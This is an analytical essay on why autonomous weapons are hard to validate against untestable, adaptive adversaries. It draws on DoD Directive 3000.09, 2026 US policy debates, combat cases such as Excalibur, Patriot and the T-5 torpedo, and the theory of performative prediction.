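# Validating autonomous weapons against adversary systems that cannot be tested

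## Testing one side of a two-sided encounter

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Examples include ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves and drones that search an area and attack what their software recognises as a target. Before an armed force puts such a weapon into service, its developer checks the code, fires the weapon at targets on a range, and runs it through simulated battles. These tests cover only one side's machine. In war, the weapon also meets the opponent's machines, some of them autonomous too, and the outcome depends on how the two sides' machines respond to each other. The developer cannot test that interaction because it does not have the opponent's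 machines.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For example, the specification for a gun that shoots down small drones might require it to detect a drone at three kilometres and hit it within ten seconds. Trials on a range can verify that it does. Validation checks whether the gun protects an airfield. A gun that meets its specification may still fail to do so if the attacker flies drones lower than the specification's writers assumed or sends forty at once. Certification is an authority's formal statement that a system meets a stated standard under stated conditions.

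Interaction risk is the chance of harmful outcomes that arise from two systems responding to each other, even if each works as designed. Accident investigators ordinarily look for a broken part or a wrong line of code, but these outcomes may involve neither.

### How an opponent defeats the usual methods

The simplest way to learn how two machines behave together is to test them together, as aircraft makers do with engines and airframes. An autonomous weapon can't be tested this way against an adversary's system because that system isn't available for the test.

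When engineers cannot test against a real system, they build a model of it. They can confidently model a bridge in high wind because the physics of wind is publicly known. An opponent keeps its algorithms secret, so a model of them is partly a guess, and testing a weapon against that model cannot expose the model's errors. A successful trial therefore shows only that the weapon can beat the model.

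Statistical testing looks more promising because it requires no insight into the adversary's system, but its results hold only if that system stays the same after the trials. The tester repeats a trial many times, counts the failures and infers a failure rate. If the adversary later changes its software, that rate is a good estimate only for the old version.

Reactivity undermines validation the most, because an opponent's system responds to what one's own system does. This makes even data from real combat unreliable. If a developer records an enemy's jamming and manoeuvres in battle and replays them to a new version of the weapon, the recording contains the enemy's responses to the old version. The enemy would have acted differently against the new one, and the recording cannot show how. Testing a representative sample of conditions is also inadequate against a reactive enemy. Fog occurs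 regardless of a sensor's weaknesses, but an enemy commander who finds a weakness will steer the fight towards it. A weapon that works in ninety-nine conditions out of a hundred may therefore fail in most of its real encounters if the enemy can bring about the hundredth.

Engineers are used to dealing with each of these difficulties separately. They can buy and test a rival firm's product even if its design is secret, and although weather changes, it does not react to the aircraft. An opponent's weapon presents all the difficulties at once, and solving one tends to leave engineers facing another. For example, a captured drone lets them examine and test the version of the software it was carrying, but the opponent can update the software in its other drones.

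### Two harmless pricing rules

The same problem can arise without hostility, as it did between two booksellers on Amazon in the spring of 2011. Both were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a work of developmental biology, and both let software set the price. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, followed the listings and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, slightly undercutting it, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times its competitor's. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller had no copy in stock and planned to buy one from the competitor if an order came in, which would make the markup sensible.

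Call the undercutting seller's price *a* and the dearer seller's price *b*. In each round the programs do this:

*a* = 0.9983 × *b*

*b* = 1.270589 × *a*

One full round therefore multiplies *b* by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that starts at $100 costs about $127 after one round, $1,078 after ten and $23.4 million after fifty-two. The real listing passed $23 million before one of the sellers reset the price.

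Suppose the undercutting seller had tested its program carefully beforehand. The tester enters a competing price of $100 and gets $99.83, then enters $5,000 and gets $4,991.50. The program gives the correct output for every input, so it passes verification. The tester could also replay a year of real competitors' prices, and the program would set its price just below each one. The higher-priced seller's tests would go equally well. Prices grow only when the two programs respond to each other, because the product of their two factors is greater than one, and each tester has only one of the factors.

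The point can be made more exactly. Beside a competitor whose factor is below 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, the undercutting program lets prices sink slowly. Beside a competitor with a higher factor, prices climb without limit. The line between the two outcomes is a fact about the competitor, and no amount of work on the undercutting program will locate the competitor on one side of it or the other. (Control engineers know a general version of this as the small-gain condition.)

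A tester who simulated a competitor with a 27 per cent markup would have found the runaway in seconds, but the tester has to think of that competitor first. Testers would more naturally imagine a seller like their own, who also undercuts by a fraction of a per cent. In that simulation, the price drifts gently down and the program looks safe.

The booksellers also faced an easier situation than any army would. Their prices were public, their rules stayed fixed, nobody had to buy the book, and neither seller wanted to harm the other.

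### From flash crashes to flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, made the military argument in an article for *Foreign Policy*, which his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, summarises in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Militaries want autonomy because the side that reacts faster has the advantage, and machines react faster than any human. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Scharre fears that accidents at that speed could make a conflict spiral out of control. His evidence comes from stock markets, where trading algorithms that act within microseconds have produced flash crashes, collapses that take only minutes. He calls the military equivalent a flash war. Regulators responded to the crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading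 in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

This argument from analogy is weaker than its vividness suggests. Flash crashes show that algorithms written by competing firms can combine to cause a collapse that none of the firms intended, but they don't show how often armed machines would do the same. The military case might be milder, because drones run out of fuel and ammunition and two fleets are not in contact every microsecond. The analogy is more informative about testing. Trading firms also keep their algorithms from one another, and regulators responded with a brake that works whatever the algorithms do. An exchange can impose that brake because all the traders use the exchange, whereas two armies at war share no such institution.

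Sceptics rightly reply that militaries have always fought opponents they could not test against. The Royal Navy could not test against the German fleet before Jutland. Armies went to war with untried weapons, learned in the first battles what did not work, and changed it. This history limits what the argument can prove, because if the lack of an opponent to test against were enough to rule out a weapon, it would have ruled out the tank.

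But the reply also depends on how those armies coped. They coped largely because people noticed that something was wrong and improvised, and autonomy removes part of that human response.

An operator who sees a weapon behaving oddly needs a few seconds to understand and intervene, and a fast exchange between machines may be over by then. The pressure to accept this comes partly from the adversary systems that developers cannot test against. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, holds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

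Identical copies also change the pattern of failure. If a hundred crewed vehicles each have a one-in-twenty chance of falling for a certain decoy, and their crews judge independently, about five will fall for it, and the chance that all hundred do is negligible. If the hundred vehicles instead run the same program, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that the program has a flaw the decoy exploits, the expected loss is still five vehicles, but there is a 95% chance that the decoy fools none of them and a 5% chance that it fools them all. The contrast is one of degree, since real crews learn from the same manuals, and real copies sit in different places and see different things. It still matters for testing, because a hundred trials with a hundred copies test only one program.

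Human crews can also improvise. If the radar screen goes blank, they can look out of the window. No specification ever listed this ability and no one validated it, but it made up for much that tests had missed. The booksellers also relied on human intervention, since someone had to step in to bring the price of the fly book down.

### "Sufficient confidence"

Directive 3000.09 addresses the opponent more directly than most published military rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the original in November 2012. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

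The directive requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that, among other things, a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a weapon fail, such as jamming, decoys, manoeuvre or deception. These measures must also provide confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or request operator input. Breaking off or requesting input replaces a little of what the missing crew supplied, but only when the software can detect that it has left its limits.

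The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and malfunctions, as well as jamming, spoofing, decoys, "other enemy countermeasures or actions" and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A developer therefore cannot excuse a weapon's failure by saying that it worked properly until the enemy interfered. The testing rules also call for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is about as close as the directive comes to addressing interaction risk.

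The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which leaves the figure to another document. Related terms are equally vague. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it requires test plans to meet "a sufficient standard" in keeping with the possible consequences of a mistake. It does not define verification or validation. Someone also has to decide which countermeasures are realistic and practicable for an opponent whose system nobody on the testing side has examined. A tester who omits a countermeasure because it seemed impracticable has followed the directive's wording, even if the enemy turns out to have it.

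There is a case for not setting a numerical threshold. If the Pentagon demanded a 95 per cent chance of success, testers could estimate that chance from trials, but the estimate would describe the weapon's performance against the imitation opponent on the range, and there is no accepted way to convert it into a figure for the real opponent. A number would therefore make the approval look more exact than the evidence allows. Weapons also differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do, so a single threshold would suit few of them.

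But without a figure, or at least a method for reaching one, "sufficient" comes to mean whatever the approving officials accept. For many autonomous weapons, those officials are two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A large enough change in the countermeasures that the Pentagon expects also calls for a new review. The Deputy Secretary can waive these officials' review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't learn from past decisions what "sufficient" has meant in practice. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress is entitled to more information, because a law described in the Congressional Research Service's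 *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* requires yearly reports to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Some of the directive's provisions make sense only if testing will miss things. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later, and a monitoring regime must be in place to catch changes in its surroundings. This is a reasonable response to an opponent who keeps changing, if the monitoring happens. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including target recognition, surveillance and decision aids. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)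 reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the GAO was asking about a separate set of Pentagon guidelines, but the finding still matters because monitoring has to make up for the limits of testing.

### The rewrite of 2026 and the Senate's bills

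The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A search of news coverage up to 2 December 2026 found no updated version. The Pentagon may have completed one without publishing it, and Congress would probably hear first, since the law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

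The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security, though at "appropriate classification levels", so the public may never see them all. It also defines two qualities that these systems should have. Reliability is the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A system facing an unknown opponent would need robustness, which is much harder to test than reliability because there is no list of the conditions outside the intended ones.

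Opinions on the directive's rewrite differ by how much people trust the military. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, was less worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He is right about the incentive, since no commander wants a weapon that fails. But a commander may have no way to find out whether a weapon works against an enemy system.

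Others would redefine what is tested. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. The choice affects validation because the more of the chain that counts as the weapon, the more places an opponent can interfere with it, and the more a realistic test has to include.

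Some senators want testing rules that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, drafted the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would copy much of the directive's testing section into law. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", including through analysis of emergent behaviour. Like the directive, the bill's testing clause sets no level of confidence, so the vagueness would become law. Each verification would be valid for three years. The bill requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests, but three years is a long time to trust a result about an opponent who can alter software in the middle of a war. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that policy in this field can be out of date within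 six months.

The Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The incident reports could be more useful than adding another qualifier to the standard, because they would show how weapons performed in use.

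Another section of the same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The Pentagon is already building a similar organisation. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the Senate's section became law, an organisation whose purpose is to field autonomous systems would also help judge whether they are ready.

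As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the authorisation bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee may then be more favourable to his bill with Coons.

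## Weapons that passed their tests and failed against a real opponent

The bill that Coons and Reed drafted would keep a weapon's test results valid for three years. In Ukraine, an American artillery shell with a good test record lost most of its accuracy in about seven months of 2023. As with most weapons whose combat records are public, a person picks the shell's target and the shell steers itself there. These records are still relevant to autonomous weapons because the opponent usually attacked the part of the task that the machine did alone.

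### Excalibur shells under Russian jamming

Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that Raytheon makes for the US Army. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell glides to them. It finds its position using GPS and an inertial unit, which calculates the shell's movement from its acceleration. A jammer on the ground can drown out the GPS signals, and a spoofer can send false ones that steer the shell to the wrong place.

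The Army had tested for jamming. In early 2014 it fired the 1b version of the shell at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports that the shell achieved the required accuracy with or without GPS jamming. The Army required 10 metres, and half of all the shells landed within 2.0 metres of the target. Reliability came out at 97 per cent, against a requirement of 90. A week after the Director's full report, the Army approved full-rate production. (Ukraine may have received earlier versions, in which case the trial does not describe the very shells that failed.)

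Published hit rates for the shells in Ukraine differ. In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which more than 50 per cent hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10 per cent several months later. Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, gives 55 per cent for January and 6 per cent for August, from a study of nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The two reports probably describe the same study. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a House subcommittee that the rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, and credited the figure to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

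The accounts agree on the final hit rate but disagree on the initial rate and how fast it fell. Patt's 70 per cent refers to Excalibur's first use in Ukraine, which may have come before the Ukrainian study began. A six-week decline and a seven-month decline could also both be right. If jammers reached different parts of the front at different times, the hit rate in each part could fall within weeks while the average for the whole front fell over months. This is a guess, since Patt does not say where or when the six-week decline occurred.

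The cost figures also don't match the January hit rate of 55 per cent. According to Kyiv Post, a successful strike cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, when at worst one shell in 19 hit. The August figures imply a cost of $100,000 a shell, so a $300,000 strike took three shells. The January hit rate would then be about 33 per cent, unless a successful strike often needed more than one hit.

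The August figure is also based on limited data. Observers had to see a shell land to count it, and according to the assessment, crews were by then firing far fewer shells and many landed unobserved. Kyiv Post adds that nobody has published what counted as a hit, and that crews may have entered the wrong target elevation or skipped programming steps. But such errors would explain the fall only if they became much more common between January and August, and jamming is a better explanation for most of it. Jamming may not explain all of it, because guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS.

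Excalibur did not recover. It takes longer to prepare than an ordinary shell, and partly for that reason Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using it before the United States stopped sending it.

A shell that passes a jamming test can still fail against other jammers, because jammers vary in power, number and position. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains how much their position can matter. A satellite receiver needs signals from at least four satellites and often has more in view. If it can recognise the direction of a jamming signal, it can ignore everything from that direction and navigate by the satellites elsewhere in the sky. With jammers in two or more directions, it may have too few satellites left. A test with one jammer would therefore show only that the receiver resists one jammer. DOT&E's summary does not describe the jammers at Yuma.

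Russian countermeasures more than once reduced the accuracy of JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Ukraine began dropping JDAMs in February 2023, to Russia's surprise. Within weeks, according to Ukrainian assessments, jamming was making them miss by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems more resistant to jamming in May. Russian forces then increased their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its low in July. The hit rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

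Drone performance similarly depends on the opponent, though the data are poorer. Patt testified that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50 per cent "efficiency", while units that waited for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20 per cent. He did not define efficiency, and units with programmers may also have better pilots.

### Patriot interceptors and Iskander missiles

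Patriot is an American air-defence system, and its PAC-3 interceptor destroys a missile by flying into it. RUSI's *Iskander* notes that PAC-3 had been effective in tests against targets representing medium-range ballistic missiles, which come down much faster than Russia's Iskander-M can. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified the Iskander-M and the Kinzhal, a related air-launched missile, so that they dive steeply or manoeuvre in the last part of their flight. It also reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September.

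Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) repeats those numbers, and The Independent's *Russia 'using deadly new missile upgrade' to bypass Ukraine's Patriot air defence* (2025) attributes them to Ukrainian Air Force data. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the August rate at 44 per cent. RUSI's analysis uses a dataset that Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled and CSIS confirmed.

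| Period | Fired | Intercepted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% | RUSI |
| January 2025 to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| August 2025 | not given | not given | 37% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| August 2025 | about 52 | not given | 44% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| September 2025 | not given | not given | 6% | Ukrainska Pravda |
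| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |

The 37 per cent figure appears twice by coincidence, once for August and once for a four-month period that includes the bad September. The rows also count slightly different mixes of missiles.

A bigger difficulty is that interceptions come in clusters. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the summer's 50 attacks, and six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions over four months. A month's interception rate therefore depends heavily on whether it included one of those six engagements, and much of a fall from 37 to 6 per cent can come from luck or a change in targets rather than a sudden change in the missile. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many of the missiles that got through never came within reach of one.

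To reduce that problem, RUSI looked separately at places known to have Patriot, such as Kyiv and Odesa. The interception rate there fell to 15 per cent over 2024, rose briefly in mid-2025 and then fell again. This suggests that the decline was real but began long before September 2025.

The cause is uncertain. RUSI considers a steeper flight path plausible. A missile that climbs higher comes down faster, and the force available for turning depends on the dynamic pressure of the air:

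*q* = ½ρ*v*²

Here ρ is the density of the air and *v* is the missile's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the turning force. The missile loses range in exchange, which would fit Russia's recent strikes on targets within 200 kilometres of territory it controlled. PAC-3 was built for faster targets and should cope with such turns, which counts against this explanation. But the older PAC-2 interceptors, which Ukraine also uses, may not cope with them.

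Better decoys may also explain the decline. An Iskander can release six from its base, and new software might make them harder for an interceptor's radar to distinguish from the missile. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) reported in mid-August that Russia might be fitting decoys to more missiles, but RUSI found no concrete evidence of improved decoys. Ukraine's Air Force also pointed to missiles arriving from different directions, which a single radar cannot cover. RUSI doubts that large coordinated attacks explain the decline, because on some readings of the data Ukraine does better against larger numbers of missiles.

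The decline is therefore consistent with Russian adaptation but does not prove it. Firstpost reports that Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, said manufacturers often use interception data to refine their missiles, which is a reason to expect adaptation. If Russia did so, Patriot's interceptions provided some of the information that made later missiles harder to stop. The October figure of 18 per cent was higher than September's, but that is too little to call a recovery.

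### The torpedo that listened

The German T-5 torpedo of the Second World War steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. It compared the sound from two underwater microphones and turned towards the louder side. An ordinary torpedo had to be aimed accurately enough to hit the ship, but the T-5 only had to pass close enough to detect its sound. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis completed after the war, says that by early 1943 Allied intelligence had learned of successful German running tests the previous summer.

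U-boats first used acoustic torpedoes in September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts, including at least two escorts with acoustic torpedoes. In a War Order, the Germans claimed to have sunk twelve escorts, four times the actual number. They overestimated because submerged crews could rarely see what their torpedoes had done.

The countermeasure was a pair of parallel steel bars or pipes that a ship towed about 200 yards behind it. Water rushing between the bars made them clatter much more loudly than the propellers, so the torpedo turned towards them, passed them, then circled and came back. The Allies already used such a device to sweep acoustic mines, and an American version for use against torpedoes was in production by July 1943, two months before the first attack. According to Legion Magazine, the Royal Canadian Navy began work on its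 own version on 21 September, while the convoys were still under attack. By January 1944 the American device was coming into general use on larger escorts, although it limited a ship's speed and interfered with its sonar.

It is hard to say how far the T-5's performance fell. The American analysis counts 32 probable hits on anti-submarine ships by the end of the war in Europe, and seven of those ships were towing a noisemaker. The protection this implies depends on what share of the ships that U-boats fired at were towing one. If the share was 22 per cent, we would expect seven hits even if the device did nothing. If it was 80 per cent, the same seven hits would mean that the device reduced the risk of being hit to about a fourteenth. The Allies usually noticed only torpedoes that hit, so they could not tell which share was closer to the truth.

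Totals for the war do not settle the question either. Gregory's *Under Water Warfare The Struggle Against the Submarine Menace 1939 -1945* cites German records of 464 torpedoes fired and 77 hits, or 17 per cent. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, gives about 640 expended, and with the Allied count of 51 probable hits the rate would be 8 per cent. Neither source separates attacks on ships with noisemakers from the rest.

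The better evidence comes from trials of two T-5s found aboard a submarine that the US Navy captured in June 1944. Engineers observed 20 runs with them that October. The noisemakers gave good protection, except when a torpedo approached from almost straight ahead. German commanders reportedly ordered crews not to fire near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. The T-5 kept sinking ships until the end of the war, but mostly ships without countermeasures.

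### Systems that beat weapons they had never met

The noisemaker's success is also evidence against too much pessimism. Its designers had no T-5 to test against for most of a year, so they drew the paths a torpedo would follow under different assumptions about how well it detected sound. They then chose a loudness and towing distance that worked for the assumptions they thought realistic. The captured torpedoes turned out to be less sensitive to sound from the rear than the designers had assumed, which should have made some hits from behind more likely. Those hits did not happen in the trials because the noise made the T-5 weave so widely that it lost ground. The design was good, but it was also lucky, since nobody had predicted this effect and engineers explained it only after the war.

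In a more recent example, a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal in May 2023, although Patriot's developers had never been able to test it against that missile. It probably succeeded because it had a margin of safety. If an interceptor has hit faster targets, a slower missile of an unfamiliar type may still fall within its limits. But a margin in speed does not guarantee a margin against decoys, and the Kinzhal belongs to the same family of missiles that later gave Patriot trouble.

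Some weapons stayed accurate despite jamming. In the Ukrainian assessments, the GBU-39, a small bomb, hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile suffers less from jamming because it also navigates by two other methods, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. But Ukraine first received the GBU-39 in November 2023, only about five months before the assessments ended, and Ukrainian officials expected weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

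### Why famous failures are a poor sample

A list of weapons that passed their tests and then failed cannot show how often this happens, because nobody compiled it by checking all the weapons that passed. Journalists are more likely to report the failure of a celebrated weapon than the continued success of an ordinary one. Their sources may also have reasons to emphasize failures. The Ukrainian officials who spoke to The Washington Post hoped to draw attention to their military's needs, so they had less reason to discuss weapons that still worked.

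Choosing cases because performance declined steeply also exaggerates the decline. A weapon that hit 70 per cent of its targets in its first weeks may have had easy targets or good luck, and its hit rate would then drop somewhat even if the enemy did nothing.

The Post's article gives a slightly fairer sample, since it covers seven Western weapons in the same war. Two had failed outright by May 2024. Ukraine had abandoned Excalibur, and the Americans were reworking GLSDB, a ground-launched version of the GBU-39. JDAMs and the guided rockets fired by HIMARS had lost accuracy but remained in use. The GBU-39, Storm Shadow and the long-range ATACMS missile were still effective, though Russian air defences could threaten the two missiles. Seven weapons against one opponent are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that some tested weapons remain effective against a real enemy.

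Secrecy could also bias the record in the opposite direction, because armies rarely publish how their weapons perform in wartime and may withdraw a bad one quietly. The cases show that a weapon can do well in tests, including tests under jamming, and still fail against a real opponent, but not how often this happens.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Some shifts would exist even if the weapon were never fielded, such as cold weather, radio reflections in a city, or allied aircraft that differ from those a bomb's designers had in mind. Others occur because the opponent sees the fielded weapon, works out how it finds its target and changes something in response.

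Timing helps to separate these explanations. A weapon that cannot cope with the terrain or the local aircraft should do badly from its first day. Excalibur and JDAM did well at first in the same country, fired from the same kinds of guns and aircraft, so those conditions do not explain the later fall. Timing is weaker evidence that Russia was responding to Excalibur in particular. Russia was also expanding its jamming against drones and rockets, which might have affected the shells even if Russia was not targeting them. JDAM's second fall, after the Americans had improved its guidance, suggests more strongly that Russia was responding to a particular weapon.

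GLSDB, which did poorly from the start, shows how the categories can overlap. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said that an adapted weapon, which experts identified as GLSDB, "didn't work for multiple reasons", including jamming. Russia had already built up its jamming against earlier weapons by the time GLSDB arrived, so GLSDB's developers faced an existing condition that they could in principle have measured and tested against. Their next version might still provoke a new response.

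*Performative Prediction* (2020), a machine learning paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, formalizes the second kind of shift. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. The theory does not require hostility, but it fits a hostile opponent well.

Let θ stand for a system's settings, *z* for a situation it meets, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss it suffers there, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. In ordinary machine learning the situations come from a fixed distribution *D*, and the developer looks for settings with a low average loss:

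*R*(θ) = E over *z* ~ *D* of ℓ(*z*; θ)

In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the settings, so *D* becomes *D*(θ):

*PR*(θ) = E over *z* ~ *D*(θ) of ℓ(*z*; θ)

The settings now affect the loss in two ways: through how the weapon handles a situation and through which situations it meets. This is why replayed combat recordings mislead. If the opponent has adapted to an old weapon with settings θ₀, a test of a new one with settings θ₁ measures:

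E over *z* ~ *D*(θ₀) of ℓ(*z*; θ₁)

The developer needs to know *PR*(θ₁), which is calculated over *D*(θ₁), but the trials sample a different distribution. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. If a shell hits 95 per cent of the time in trials, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points after 100 shots and 0.2 after 10,000. If the opponent's response cuts the real rate to 10 per cent, the estimate is about 85 points too high after either number of shots.

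More data solves the problem when a weapon fails because of a change in conditions that do not react to it, such as weather. If a seeker fails in snow, engineers can collect data in snow, correct the seeker and test it there again.

A reactive opponent can also make testers choose the wrong design. Suppose a weapon can use radio channel A or channel B, and the enemy can jam only one at a time. The weapon hits 90 per cent of the time on a clear channel and 20 per cent on a jammed one. The enemy is currently jamming B, so A does better in every test. Once the weapons go into service on A, the enemy jams A and the hit rate drops to 20 per cent. B now does better in new tests, and the cycle repeats. If half the weapons use each channel, the average hit rate is 55 per cent whichever one the enemy jams. This mix would have done much worse than A in the original tests, even though it does much better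 once the enemy reacts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on fresh data settles on stable settings, instead of cycling, if the loss function is well behaved and the data distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the settings. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the distribution responds, γ how sharply the loss curves and β how quickly its slope can change. An enemy who moves all his jamming in response to one change of channel responds too strongly to meet this condition.

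Their basic model also makes the problem easier than it is in war. It treats *D*(θ) as a fixed response to the current settings, which means the same weapon always meets the same reaction. A real army remembers past encounters, so if the developer returned to channel A after a year, the enemy might recognise the signal and jam it on the first day. A developer who knew the whole function *D*(θ) could choose good settings in advance, but the only way to observe the real opponent's response is to field the weapon, which gives the opponent data too.

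## Building a threat model from intelligence and captured equipment

Intelligence analysts can learn about an opponent's weapons from the signals they transmit and from weapons that crash, fail to explode or land intact. Analysts use this evidence to build a threat model, a description of an opponent's system detailed enough to test against. The evidence usually shows what a system is made of long before it shows how the system chooses what to do, which is what testers of autonomous weapons most need to know.

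### From recorded signals to software

Analysts usually start with what they can record at a distance. Receivers on aircraft, ships and satellites pick up signals from enemy radars and radio links, and analysts measure each signal's frequency, strength, pulse timing and direction. Engineers can use those measurements to build a transmitter that sends the same signal. They can't yet predict how the enemy system will respond to a new kind of jamming, because the recordings show only how it behaved under the conditions at the time. Radar tracks and video add speed, height and manoeuvres, but not the reasons for them. A drone that turns away from a gun may have detected the gun or reached the next point on its route.

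Analysts use wreckage to add a drone's size, materials, engine and electronic parts to the threat model. Russia received its first Shahed-136 attack drones from Iran in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck near Kupiansk on 13 September, according to Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera's *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026). Labels are less reliable than physical parts, since this drone was Iranian but carried the Russian name Geran-2.

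Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes many of these examinations, known as teardowns. In June 2025 it described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said searches for and selects targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the V2U's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor that can run image recognition on board. The drone has only one satellite navigation module, so the service inferred that Russia had probably stopped relying on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. The V2U also has a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, and presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground.

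The words "probably" and "presumably" mark claims that the parts list can't confirm. A Jetson Orin can run many different programs, so finding one in the drone shows only what the drone could do. A tester would want to know whether the V2U can still attack after it loses its mobile connection, and whether fresh snow would keep it from matching the ground to its stored photographs, but can't tell either from the parts. TechRadar notes that nobody outside Ukrainian intelligence has confirmed the V2U's AI capability.

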